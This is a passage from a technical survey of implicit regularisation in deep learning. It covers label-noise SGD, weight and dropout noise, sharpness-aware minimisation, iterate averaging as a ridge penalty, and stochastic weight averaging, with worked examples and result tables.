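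The theorem does not cover matrix completion. Razin and Cohen's problem violates restricted isometry because all three measurements are zero for a matrix whose only nonzero entry is the unknown one, however large that entry is.

Without the assumption, flatness can favour something else. Gatmiry and colleagues worked out the case of a single measurement. If that measurement is the sum of the diagonal entries of a symmetric M, the lowest trace is proportional to the sum of σ^(2 − 2/N). This is the nuclear norm for two factors, but as the number of factors grows it approaches the squared Frobenius norm, which is 10 for both the rank-2 matrix diag(3,1) and the rank-1 matrix diag(√10,0). Extra depth therefore weakens the preference for low rank here, although it strengthened that preference in matrix completion.

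### Noise in the labels, the weights and the hidden units

A network can reach flat solutions by training on noisy labels. Label-noise SGD adds fresh random noise to the target at every step. In the problem with two weights, let e be the difference between the noisy target and w₁w₂. One step adds ηew₂ to w₁ and ηew₁ to w₂, and a line of algebra gives

new (w₂² − w₁²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (w₂² − w₁²)

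Each step therefore shrinks the imbalance w₂² − w₁², whatever the sign of the noise. Starting from (1,4), with a learning rate of 0.01 and noise of variance 1, the imbalance falls by about 95% in 30,000 steps. Without noise, the weights would stay at (1,4), where e is zero. The effect depends on the square of the learning rate, so it would disappear with infinitely small steps.

Gatmiry and colleagues compared label-noise SGD with plain mini-batch SGD on networks with 2, 3, 5 and 10 layers. Label-noise SGD found flatter solutions with a low test loss, while plain SGD reached solutions with a much higher test loss. Plain SGD gets its noise from choosing examples at random, and this noise disappears once the network fits every example, because the gradients are then zero. Theorems about label-noise SGD may therefore not apply to plain SGD.

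Another option is to perturb the weights. In the method studied by Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, each step adds random noise with standard deviation s to the weights, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. In the two-weight problem, the average loss becomes

½(w₁w₂ − 4)² + (s²/2)(w₁² + w₂²) + s⁴/2

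The middle term is a weight-decay penalty on two factors, so it acts as a nuclear norm penalty on their product. Orvieto and colleagues derived the corresponding result for two-layer linear networks with arbitrary inputs, where the penalty is on the nuclear norm of the network's outputs on the training set.

The last term makes training harder in wide networks because it grows with the number of hidden units. With d units it becomes s⁴d/2, since each unit contributes a product of two random numbers. For s = 0.1, the useful penalty at the flattest solution is 0.04 for any number of units, while the last term grows from 0.005 with 100 units to 0.5 with 10,000. The last term does not depend on the weights, so it leaves the best solution unchanged, but the random fluctuations in the output that produce it also make the gradients very noisy. Orvieto and colleagues found the same problem in ReLU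 networks.

Perturbing one randomly chosen layer at a time, with proportionally more variance, removes these products of noise and keeps the useful penalty. This raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 0.3 points, from about 94.4%. Perturbing all layers at once helped only when the noise was very small and hurt accuracy when s was above 0.1. As with noisy inputs, the amount of noise replaces λ and still needs tuning.

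Dropout has a similar effect. Suppose that a two-layer linear network has d hidden units, that dropout keeps each unit with probability p, and that it multiplies the output of the remaining ones by 1/p. For uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, the randomness then adds

((1 − p)/p) × the sum over units of ‖aₖ‖²‖bₖ‖²

to the average squared error, where aₖ and bₖ are the outgoing and incoming weights of unit k. For a given product matrix, the smallest possible sum is its squared nuclear norm divided by d. With two hidden units, that is 8 for diag(3,1) and 5 for diag(√10,0), so dropout favours the matrix of lower rank. The division by d means that the penalty weakens as the layer gets wider, unless p falls too.

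### The penalty hidden in a finite learning rate

In nonlinear networks, theorists have to approximate. Barrett and Dherin (2021) and Smith and colleagues (2021) started from the fact that gradient descent takes straight steps, while a path of infinitely small steps curves as the gradient changes. During the time that corresponds to one step, the curved path moves the weights by

−η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L

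plus smaller terms, where H is the Hessian. The straight step moves them by −η∇L, so it differs from the curved path by −(η²/2)H∇L. Adding (η/4)‖∇L‖² to the loss would change the curved path by the same amount, since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L. For L = ½w² and η = 0.1, for example, one step multiplies w by 0.9. The curved path multiplies it by 0.9048 without the extra term and by 0.9003 with it.

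For SGD, the extra term contains the gradients of the mini-batches, as Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* On average, SGD approximately minimises

L(w) + (η/4) × the average of ‖∇L_B(w)‖² over mini-batches B

The strength of this implicit penalty rises with the learning rate, and the penalty itself is larger for small mini-batches because their gradients vary more. It is zero at any solution that fits every example exactly.

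This penalty concerns derivatives with respect to the weights, while the simplicity of a function depends on derivatives with respect to the inputs. The first layer connects the two. Write an output as g(W₁x), and let s now be the vector of derivatives of g with respect to W₁x. The derivative of the output with respect to W₁ has norm ‖s‖‖x‖, and its derivative with respect to x is W₁ᵀs. Therefore

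‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖₂/‖x‖) × ‖∇_W₁ f‖

A smaller gradient with respect to the weights thus lowers an upper bound on the gradient with respect to the input, as long as the spectral norm of W₁ does not grow enough to offset the reduction.

*Why neural networks find simple solutions* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2022) uses an argument of this kind to connect the hidden penalty to geometric complexity, its term for the squared Frobenius norm of the input-output Jacobian, averaged over the training examples. Hoffman and colleagues penalised the same quantity directly, except that Dherin and colleagues always measure it before the network's final activation function.

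In their experiments on image classifiers, geometric complexity fell as they strengthened weight decay, a spectral penalty or an explicit penalty on ‖∇L_B‖². It also fell as they added noise to more of the labels, and they report that larger learning rates and smaller mini-batches lower it. They used SGD without momentum and changed one setting at a time, so other parts of the training setup are unlikely to explain the results. A network they trained on ten points from a parabola started close to the zero function and became more complex only gradually as it fitted the points.

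Many methods reduce geometric complexity, so we cannot tell from a low value which of them a training procedure resembles. If weight averaging lowered it, we could not conclude that averaging acts like a spectral penalty rather than like weight decay or a higher learning rate. A low value also does not imply that the Jacobian has low rank.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation and feature rank

Better evidence about low-rank features comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021. SAM looks for weights around which the loss stays low. At each step it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Each step therefore takes two gradient computations instead of one.

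*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) measures the rank of a layer's features as the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of their variance. The table compares published ImageNet models trained in the standard way to ones trained with SAM. The two ViT models are vision transformers, and the Mixer is an image classifier without attention layers.

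| Where in the network | ViT-B/16, standard | with SAM | ViT-B/32, standard | with SAM | Mixer-B/16, standard | with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 412 | 346 | 390 | 362 | 425 | 369 |
| Three quarters | 467 | 426 | 484 | 440 | 301 | 477 |
| End | 680 | 617 | 672 | 654 | 695 | 620 |

SAM lowered the rank everywhere except three quarters of the way through the Mixer, where the rank rose by 58%. The largest drop was from 595 to 314, in a bigger vision transformer. Andriushchenko and colleagues traced the lower rank in two-layer ReLU networks to hidden units that SAM switches off entirely, but they found more complicated mechanisms in deep networks.

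The lower rank does not seem to cause SAM's better generalisation. In ResNet-18 classifiers, the rank kept falling as ρ grew, while the test error first fell and then rose. Andriushchenko and colleagues also directly forced features to have low rank and found no improvement in generalisation on natural data. So even if averaging produces low-rank features, as Chen and Lee claim, these may be a by-product of whatever improves accuracy.

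Andriushchenko and colleagues excluded the last block of their ResNets because the features just before the output tend towards a rank equal to the number of classes, with or without SAM. Chen and Lee's claim concerns that layer, so low rank there is weak evidence of an effect from averaging unless the unaveraged network has a clearly higher rank.

### Does SGD seek flat minima?

SAM is designed to look for flat regions. Researchers disagree about whether plain SGD also tends towards them, and Kamber and Parhi cite Xu and colleagues as evidence that it does not.

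Xu and colleagues start from the hidden penalty on mini-batch gradients. When a network trained with squared error fits the data well, the remaining errors are mostly label noise, and the penalty multiplies each output's squared sensitivity to the weights by the variance of that output's noise. The trace of the Hessian adds up the same squared sensitivities without multiplying them by the noise variances. The two are proportional only if the noise is equally strong for every output and uncorrelated between outputs.

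Suppose a network has two outputs, with noise variances of 1 and 100. If both squared sensitivities are 2, the trace is 4 and the weighted sum is 202. If they are 6 and 1, the trace is 7 but the weighted sum is 106. SGD would favour the second solution, although it is sharper.

For deep linear networks, Xu and colleagues found an exact formula for the sharpness of the solution that minimises this penalty. When the noise is equal across outputs, this solution is the flattest one. In the simplest case with unequal noise, a very deep network with two outputs ends up about 3 times as sharp as the flattest solution if one output's noise has 10 times the standard deviation of the other's, and about 25 times as sharp if it has 100 times. Earlier theorems about label noise seem to conflict with this result because they covered networks with a single output, where noise cannot differ between outputs.

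Xu and colleagues saw the same tendency in small nonlinear networks, including transformers, on regression and classification. In a linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening, which links the sharpening to mini-batch noise. They suggest that language models may sharpen for this reason, since words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns, but they did not test this on large models. The theory also assumes a small learning rate, and they acknowledge that a very large one might suppress the effect.

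*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (June 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a different measure. It in effect divides the curvature of the loss by the Fisher information, which describes how strongly a change in the weights alters the network's predictions. In the long run, SGD spends more time near the flatter, in this sense, of two minima with equal loss. In a simplified case, the ratio of the times is the ratio of the sharpness values raised to the power d/2, up to a bounded factor, where d is the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, a 1% difference in sharpness would give a time ratio of about 145.

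The two results are compatible, because a minimum can be sharp as measured by the ordinary trace and flat relative to the Fisher information. Together they show that the claim "SGD seeks flat minima" is too vague to support an argument about simplicity. Gatmiry and colleagues connected the nuclear norm to the ordinary trace, which SGD does not reliably minimise.

### When flat solutions generalise

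A flat solution can also perform poorly on new data, because rescaling the layers of a bad solution can make it flatter without changing the function. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) asked in *Flatness and Generalization* how far such rescaling can go in two-layer networks, including ReLU networks, that fit their training data exactly. The inputs were random, and the correct answer depended on only a few directions in the input space.

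Some bad solutions have hidden units that point away from the directions that matter, and rescaling provably cannot make them as flat as the flattest solution. With n training examples, a ReLU network of this kind stays sharper by a factor of at least about √n, or roughly 100 for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

For a narrower class of problems, in which the true function is a sum of functions that each depend on one direction of the input, they proved that every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalises well. The result assumes that the labels have little noise and that the network can approximate the true function closely. Random inputs also matter, because Vardhan and colleagues point to two earlier constructions that restrict inputs to a few discrete values, and in both, even the flattest solutions fail on new data.

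Their guarantee covers only solutions that are nearly as flat as possible. Even if averaging finds a flatter point than the last step of SGD, that point could still be far sharper than the flattest solution, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing about its accuracy.

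## Averaging SGD iterates as a ridge penalty of adjustable strength

In linear regression with squared error, a suitable weighted average of the iterates (the weight vectors that training passes through) equals the solution that a ridge penalty would give, so weight averaging can replace the penalty exactly. The ridge penalty is the squared Frobenius penalty for a single weight vector. However, this average has to give the earliest iterates the most weight, whereas Chen and Lee average only late ones.

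### A model with one weight

Suppose that a model has a single weight w and the loss (a/2)(w − w\*)², where a is the curvature and w\* the minimum. Adding the ridge penalty (λ/2)w² moves the minimum to the point where a(w − w\*) + λw = 0, which is

w = w\* × a/(a + λ)

Now leave the penalty out and run gradient descent from zero with a learning rate of η. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to w\* by 1 − ηa, so after k steps

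w_k = w\*(1 − (1 − ηa)^k)

Average these iterates with coefficients that shrink by a constant factor q from one step to the next. Iterate k gets the coefficient (1 − q)q^k, where q = 1/(1 + λη), and the coefficients add up to one. Summing the geometric series gives an average of

w\* × [1 − (1 − q)/(1 − q(1 − ηa))]

Substituting for q turns the fraction into λ/(a + λ). The average is therefore w\* × a/(a + λ), exactly the ridge solution.

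For w\* = 3, a = 1, λ = 1 and η = 0.5, q is 2/3 and the ridge solution is 1.5.

| Step | Iterate | Coefficient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.148 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 2.625 | 0.099 | 0.259 |
| 4 | 2.813 | 0.066 | 0.185 |
| 5 onwards | 2.91 to 3 | 0.132 | 0.389 |
| Total | | 1 | 1.5 |

The same coefficients work for any number of weights, because q does not depend on the curvature. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent moves independently along each principal direction of curvature, and the average keeps a fraction a/(a + λ) of the unpenalised solution in each, as a ridge penalty does. With λ = 1, this is 91% in a direction with curvature 10 and 9% in a direction with curvature 0.1. Both methods shrink the solution most in the directions that the data constrain least, where the early iterates have also moved least.

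### Random stopping and gradient noise

Neu and Rosasco (2018), in *Iterate averaging as regularization for stochastic gradient descent*, proved the corresponding result for SGD on linear regression with a constant learning rate, where each step uses one randomly drawn example. The expected value of the geometric average converges to the ridge solution for the whole data distribution. (Their printed formula has an extra factor of 1/(1 + λη), because their expression for the iterates starts counting one step later.)

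The proof treats the average as the expected result of stopping at random. If training stops with probability 1 − q before each step, it ends after exactly k steps with probability (1 − q)q^k, which is the coefficient of iterate k in the average. The jth step happens with probability q^j, so on average it contributes q^j times its full movement. Gradient descent on the penalised loss, with a slightly lower learning rate of η/(1 + λη), moves exactly q^j times as far at its jth step as unpenalised descent does, so the movements add up to the same total.

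Earlier theory linked ridge penalties to early stopping at a fixed step, around 1/(λη). In the example that is step 2, where the weight is 2.25 rather than the ridge solution's 1.5. Neu and Rosasco's result shows that the match is exact if the stopping time is random.

However, a match in expectation doesn't guarantee that any single run ends near the ridge solution. If each gradient in the one-weight model contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, then for a = λ = 1 and η = 0.01 the average varies around 1.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.035. Reducing this variation requires a lower learning rate. A longer run doesn't help, because about 95% of the total coefficient falls on the first 300 steps.

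Neu and Rosasco found the same problem in their bound on the test error. After n steps, the noise term contains the factor

ηλ/2 + 1/n

where an equal-weight average would have only 1/n. If ηλ = 1/n, the factor is 1.5 times as large. For n = 10,000 and ηλ = 0.01, it is 51 times as large. The shrinkage reduces another factor in the same term, so the total can still fall, but strong regularisation through averaging can increase the variance, which a true ridge penalty never does. They suggest geometric averaging for small datasets and for data with some very flat directions. For other data they suggest tail averaging, which gives equal coefficients to all iterates after a certain step.

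### Other learning rates and optimisers

A constant learning rate is unusual in practice. *Obtaining Adjustable Regularization for Free via Iterate Averaging* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) extends the result to changing learning rates and several other optimisers. It compares a run on the original loss with a run on the penalised loss, step by step. If each step of the penalised run is a scaled-down copy of the corresponding step of the original run, the scaling factors determine the averaging coefficients, because the factor for each step must equal the sum of the coefficients of all later iterates.

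If the learning rates η₀, η₁, … vary, the total coefficient left after iterate k is the product of 1/(1 + λη_i) for i from 0 to k, so a higher learning rate uses up more of the total in one step. Computing the average requires only the stored iterates and the learning rates. Wu and colleagues also bounded how far a noisy average can deviate from its expected value, whereas Neu and Rosasco's result covers only convergence in expectation.

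The penalty that averaging reproduces depends on the optimiser. Preconditioned SGD multiplies every gradient by a fixed matrix Q⁻¹, and the average of its path solves the problem with the penalty (λ/2)wᵀQw. If Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, as in Newton's method, the path leads straight to the minimum and the penalised solution is w\*/(1 + λ). All directions then shrink by the same factor, instead of the flat ones shrinking most. Adam also rescales gradients, but its scaling changes during training, so the theorem doesn't apply.

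Neu and Rosasco left open whether averaging would work for accelerated methods. Wu and colleagues found suitable averaging coefficients for Nesterov's method, which carries part of the previous movement into each step. The coefficients again fall geometrically, but at a different rate.

They also covered kernel ridge regression, which fits nonlinear functions using a matrix of similarities between training examples. Here the averaging coefficients are matrices with a row and a column for every training example, so computing the average takes much more computation than adding up scaled copies of the iterates.

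### Losses that are not quadratic

The exact match depends on constant curvature along the path. For a loss whose curvature varies between two positive numbers α and β, Wu and colleagues obtained only a range. With a single weight and coefficients chosen for a penalty of strength λ, the average lies between the ridge solutions for strengths

λ − (β − α) and λ + (β − α)

The theorem also requires λ to be larger than β − α. If the curvature varies between α = 1 and β = 3, the average for λ = 3 lies between the solutions for penalty strengths 1 and 5, and the theorem gives no result for a λ of 2 or less. It therefore doesn't cover weak penalties unless the loss is almost quadratic.

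For several weights, Wu and colleagues give the same limits for each coordinate separately, but these can fail when the coordinates interact. One example is a quadratic loss whose matrix of second derivatives has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), with its minimum at (1, 0.1). Its curvature ranges from 1 to 3. For λ = 3, the average is exactly the ridge solution of that strength, and its second coordinate is −0.0875. This lies outside the range between the second coordinates for strengths 1 and 5, which are −0.0625 and −0.0771. The limits fail here because the proof assumes that the slope along each coordinate depends only on that coordinate.

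The match in the experiments was better than the theory guarantees. For a logistic regression classifier trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, the average of the iterates stayed close to the corresponding ridge-penalised solution, with a somewhat larger error for SGD than for full gradient descent. However, the penalty was strong. With λ = 4 and a learning rate of 0.01, random stopping would end training after 25 steps on average, in a run of 500.

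Early stopping without averaging resembles a ridge penalty for a wider class of losses, but less closely. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) compares points on a gradient descent path with ridge solutions of matching strength for any smooth convex loss. The ratio of their norms lies between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees. In logistic regression with more weights than examples, the distance between the two paths can grow without limit.

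None of these theorems covers ordinary deep networks, whose losses are not convex. Very wide networks can train almost like kernel models, and Wu and colleagues conjecture that averaging could act as a ridge penalty in that case.

### One training run for many penalty strengths

With this equivalence, an engineer can try many penalty strengths on one stored path. In the one-weight example, the stored iterates give 1.5 for λ = 1. Changing q to 1/1.1 gives 2.5, the ridge solution for λ = 0.2, and changing it to 1/3.5 gives 0.5, the solution for λ = 5. Neu and Rosasco point out that the averaging is also easy to parallelise. Several machines can each average one stretch of the path before one machine combines the results, whereas the steps of a penalised run must be computed in order.

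This answers Chen and Lee's objection about tuning, but an engineer still has to choose λ, and the length of the run limits how small it can be. The run has to be much longer than 1/(λη) steps, so a λ of 0.0001 with a learning rate η of 0.1 needs well over 100,000 steps. Storing the path also takes space, but an engineer who picks a few values of λ in advance can keep one running sum for each instead.

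Wu and colleagues tested the idea on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They trained each for 300 epochs, saved the weights once per epoch, and averaged the last 240 sets. They left out the first 60 because the networks were still too unstable. After averaging, they recomputed the statistics in the normalisation layers with one pass over the training data. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

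| Network and dataset | After training | After averaging | Training time | Averaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.54 | 93.18 | 4.5 hours | 47 seconds |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.54 | 94.72 | 8.3 hours | 56 seconds |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.62 | 76.24 | 8.3 hours | 58 seconds |

The standard deviations across runs were at most 0.22 points before averaging and 0.06 after, so the gains are probably real. Most of the averaging time was spent reading files and recomputing the statistics. For VGG-16, the averaging itself and the evaluation took about 7 seconds.

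Wu and colleagues describe the coefficients as a geometric distribution with a success probability of 0.99, the best of four values they tried. Such a distribution would put 99% of the total on a single set of weights, so 0.99 is more likely the ratio between successive coefficients. In a linear model with the same initial learning rate of 0.1 and 500 steps per epoch, that ratio would correspond to λ ≈ 0.0002.

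All of these networks were also trained with weight decay of strength 0.0005, so the results show that averaging can add something to a penalty, but not that it can replace one. A brief test in their appendix addresses replacement more directly. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, and averaging raised its accuracy from 92.95% to 93.21%, a gain of 0.26 points. Weight decay without averaging reached 94.54%, a gain of 1.59 points, or about six times as much.

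This is only one network on one dataset, but the large gap is not surprising. Weight decay helps networks with normalisation layers largely by changing the training steps, which averaging stored weights cannot do.

### Which solutions an average can reach

The equivalence concerns ridge penalties, but Chen and Lee's claim is about low rank. The earlier example comparing norm penalties shows the difference. Its loss was half the squared distance between a matrix X and diag(3,1), and at λ = 1 the penalised solutions were diag(1.5, 0.5) for the squared Frobenius norm, diag(2,1) for the spectral norm and diag(2,0) for the nuclear norm.

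Gradient descent from zero on this loss passes through

X_k = (1 − (1 − η)^k) × diag(3,1)

Every iterate is a multiple of diag(3,1), so every average of iterates is one too, whatever the coefficients. Every nonzero average therefore has the same effective rank as diag(3,1), 1.75. An average can equal diag(1.5, 0.5), but it can't equal diag(2,1) or diag(2,0); the nearest it can get to these is diag(2.1, 0.7) and diag(1.8, 0.6). In this problem, averaging can imitate a Frobenius penalty of any strength but never makes the matrix closer to low rank.

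Wu and colleagues noticed a similar obstacle for the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets some weights exactly to zero. Averages with non-negative coefficients lie in the convex hull of the path, the smallest convex region that contains all the iterates. Even for a quadratic loss with two weights, this region contains all the ridge solutions but not all the L1 solutions. The nuclear norm of a diagonal matrix is the L1 norm of its diagonal, so the same obstacle prevents averaging from producing diag(2,0).

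### Unequal curvature and factorised weights

The path in this example is straight only because the loss is equally curved in every direction. Suppose instead that the loss is

(a/2)(x − 3)² + (b/2)(y − 1)²

for the diagonal entries x and y, plus a quadratic term that keeps the other two entries at zero. The table shows the solutions for λ = 1, where "average" means the average with the ridge coefficients.

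| a | b | Average | Its effective rank | Spectral solution | Nuclear solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | diag(1.5, 0.5) | 1.75 | diag(2,1) | diag(2,0) |
| 10 | 1 | diag(2.73, 0.5) | 1.54 | diag(2.9, 1) | diag(2.9, 0) |
| 1 | 10 | diag(1.5, 0.91) | 1.94 | diag(2,1) | diag(2, 0.9) |

When the larger entry has the higher curvature, training fits that entry first and the average has a lower effective rank than diag(3,1). The effective rank is higher than that of diag(3,1) when the smaller entry has the higher curvature. Averaging can therefore move a matrix towards or away from low rank, depending on the data.

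Averaging still can't lower the ordinary rank here. If the learning rate is low enough to avoid overshooting, y is positive in every iterate after the first, so any average with non-negative coefficients also has positive y unless it is the zero matrix. For a = 10 and b = 1, training with infinitely small steps passes through diag(2.9, 0.29), and no average with x = 2.9 has a smaller y.

Factorised weights bend the path much more. Suppose X is a product of two matrices, as in a two-layer linear network, and a = b = 1 again. Suppose also that the factors match and both singular values of the product start at 0.01. By the growth law for factorised matrices, the smaller singular value is only about 0.08 when the larger reaches 2, so the product is then close to the nuclear solution diag(2,0).

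An average of iterates from around that moment would also be close to diag(2,0), but so would the result of stopping there. The preference for low rank comes from the training path, and in this problem it disappears if training continues, because the product ends at diag(3,1). An average of late iterates would again have an effective rank of 1.75. The ridge coefficients also no longer have a guaranteed effect, because the loss is not quadratic in the factors and the engineer averages the factors, not their product.

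### What an average of late iterates does instead

Most averages in deep learning give early iterates little or no influence. In an exponential moving average (EMA), the coefficients are multiplied by a factor α, slightly below one, with each step back in time, whereas the averaging coefficients that give the ridge solution shrink with each step forward. In the one-weight example, all late iterates are close to 3, so averaging them gives about 3 rather than the ridge solution of 1.5.

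Li and Gu (2025), in *Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average*, analysed such averages for linear regression. They split the test error into a bias, which remains from the starting point, and a variance, which comes from noise. The bias decays exponentially with the number of steps N, as it does without averaging. For a direction with curvature a, and with noise of variance 1 in the labels, the variance without averaging is of order

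min(ηa, Nη²a²)

With an EMA, it also can't exceed the order of 1 − α. This cap lowers the variance only where a is above (1 − α)/η.

The experiment used data with 2,000 directions, with curvatures of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, a learning rate of 0.2 and an α of 0.995. With these values, the cap applies only to curvatures above 0.025, which occur in the six steepest directions. In the steepest one, it lowers the variance from the order of 0.2 to the order of 0.005. A ridge penalty, by contrast, shrinks the solution most in the flattest directions.

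Li and Gu also found that an EMA has the same variance, up to constant factors, as an equal-weight average of the last 1/(1 − α) iterates (200 here). Getting the same exponential decay of the bias from the equal-weight average requires knowing the length of the run in advance.

An average of late iterates can still resemble a ridge solution, because SGD never learns the flattest directions in a run of limited length. *A Simplified Analysis of SGD for Linear Regression with Weight Averaging* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter proof of earlier bounds for tail averaging. The bounds separate directions with curvature above 1/(ηN) from flatter ones, where N is now the number of averaged steps.

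Suppose we train for 2,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and average the iterates from the second half. In expectation, the average keeps 1.5% of the full solution in a direction with curvature 0.001 and more than 99.99% in a direction with curvature 1. A ridge penalty with λ = 0.05 would keep 2.0% and 95.2%, respectively. The two agree fairly well in the flat direction, but the penalty leaves a noticeable bias in the steep one. The last iterate would keep 2.0% and practically 100%, so the resemblance to a ridge penalty comes from the length of the run, not from averaging.

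Late averaging can replace a falling learning rate more convincingly than it can replace a norm penalty, since averaging and lowering the learning rate both reduce noise. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) proved that averaged SGD can learn certain linear regression problems at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, with a schedule that doesn't depend on the length of the run. They then trained language models with 150 and 300 million weights at a constant learning rate and averaged the weights over a window that grew with the run. The final loss was close to that from gradually lowering the learning rate on a cosine schedule tuned separately for each training length.

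### Is the ridge solution worth imitating?

Reproducing a ridge solution exactly is not always the best use of a training path. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares full-batch gradient descent with ridge regression by their excess risk, the error on new data beyond that of the best linear model. It assumes that the true relationship is linear with added noise, and that the signal is not too strong relative to the noise. For every problem that meets these conditions, gradient descent with a suitable stopping time has at most a constant times the excess risk of ridge regression. For some problems, its excess risk falls much faster than that of ridge regression as the data grow, even with the optimal λ.

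The geometric average of a full-batch path is the ridge solution, so the same comparison applies to that average. An engineer who has stored the path could pick a single iterate instead of averaging and would lose at most a constant factor.

SGD that sees each example once doesn't have this guarantee. Suppose the variance of the data along its ith principal direction falls as 1/i². If the correct answer depends mainly on the high-variance directions, the risk of ridge regression may fall only as n^(−0.80) with n examples, while SGD's falls as n^(−0.89), up to logarithmic factors. A single pass is enough to learn these directions almost completely, whereas the penalty keeps shrinking the weights along them. If the answer depends more on the low-variance directions, the exponents can be −0.29 for ridge regression and −0.20 for SGD, because one pass is too short to learn those directions. With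 a million examples, the two risks differ by a factor of more than three in either case, ignoring constants.

These exponents are for the last iterate of SGD with a falling learning rate, but Wu and colleagues note that their discussion also applies to tail averages. An earlier paper, *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (2021), reported that within certain classes of problems, SGD almost always matched or beat tuned ridge regression. In linear regression more generally, averaging late iterates can give much lower or much higher test error than the ridge penalty, depending on which directions carry the signal.

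## What weight averaging does in deep networks

Averages of late iterates do not reproduce a ridge penalty, so any benefit they bring in deep learning needs another explanation. Researchers have proposed that averaging finds flatter or more central points, that it cancels gradient noise as a falling learning rate does, and that it acts as an implicit penalty. On a quadratic loss, averaging only cancels noise. On other losses, a high learning rate also shifts the average towards flatter regions, which amounts to a weak penalty on curvature.

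### The SWA algorithm

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA) as a small change to ordinary training:

1. Train with SGD as usual, for about 75% of the normal number of epochs or for all of them.
2. Continue at a constant learning rate, or at one that falls during each cycle of a few epochs and then jumps back up.
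3. Collect the weights at the end of each epoch, or at the lowest learning rate of each cycle.
4. After each collection, update the average to (n × average + new weights)/(n + 1), where n is the number of sets already in it.
5. At the end, recompute the batch-normalisation statistics with one pass over the training data.

The last step is necessary because a batch-normalisation layer stores the mean and standard deviation of its inputs, and these depend on the weights. Suppose a unit receives two uncorrelated inputs with a standard deviation of 1. With weights (1,0) or (0,1), its output also has a standard deviation of 1. With the averaged weights (0.5, 0.5), the standard deviation is 0.71, so the stored value of 1 would be wrong.

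SWA needs memory for one more copy of the weights. Izmailov and colleagues put this at around 10% of total memory use even for large networks, because training also has to store the outputs of every layer. Averaging adds little computation, since it takes one weighted sum per epoch and an epoch contains hundreds of gradient steps.

An exponential moving average (EMA) also needs one extra copy, but engineers usually update it after every step:

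average ← β × average + (1 − β) × new weights

The factor β is slightly below one, so old weights count for less and less in an EMA, whereas SWA counts all those sampled since its starting point equally. An EMA with a larger β removes more noise but lags further behind weights that are still improving. If a weight moves at a steady speed, an EMA with β = 0.99 is 99 steps behind it.

The table gives some of the original test accuracies in percent. A budget is the number of epochs after which ordinary SGD with a falling learning rate stopped improving.

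| Network and dataset | SGD | SWA, one budget | SWA, 1.5 budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 72.55 | 73.91 | 74.27 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 78.49 | 79.77 | 80.35 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.82 | 81.46 | 82.15 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.25 | 93.59 | 93.64 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 95.28 | 95.56 | 95.83 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.18 | 96.45 | 96.79 |

On ImageNet, ten more epochs with stochastic weight averaging (SWA) raised a published ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.15% to 76.97%. This comparison is less convincing because the baseline did not get the extra epochs. All the CIFAR networks also used weight decay, so SWA improved results alongside a norm penalty rather than in place of one.

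Izmailov and colleagues found that an EMA combined with the usual falling learning rate did about as well as SGD without averaging. The gains in the table therefore depend on keeping the learning rate high while collecting weights. The best constant rate was usually between the highest and lowest rates of the normal schedule.

The SWA paper also compares SWA with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. If the collected weights are close together, the two methods' predictions differ only by an amount on the order of the squared distance between the weights. On CIFAR-100, networks collected one after another agreed on the label of at most 87.33% of test images, while the averaged network and the ensemble agreed on 95.26%. An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation to use as the single network SWA produces.

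### Removing noise from a quadratic loss

Take again the loss (a/2)(w − 3)² with curvature a = 1, for which a ridge penalty of strength λ = 1 moves the solution from 3 to 1.5. Suppose that each gradient contains independent noise with a standard deviation of σ = 1. One SGD step multiplies the distance from 3 by 1 − ηa and adds noise of variance η²σ². After many steps these effects balance, and the weight varies around 3 with variance

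ησ²/(a(2 − ηa))

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, use this model to compare ways of reducing noise. An EMA multiplies the variance by

(1 − β)(1 + βb)/((1 + β)(1 − βb)), where b = 1 − ηa

The table shows the result for β = 0.99.

| Learning rate | Variance of the latest weight | Variance of the EMA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0526 | 0.0046 | 91% |
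| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.00050 | 0.00045 | 9% |

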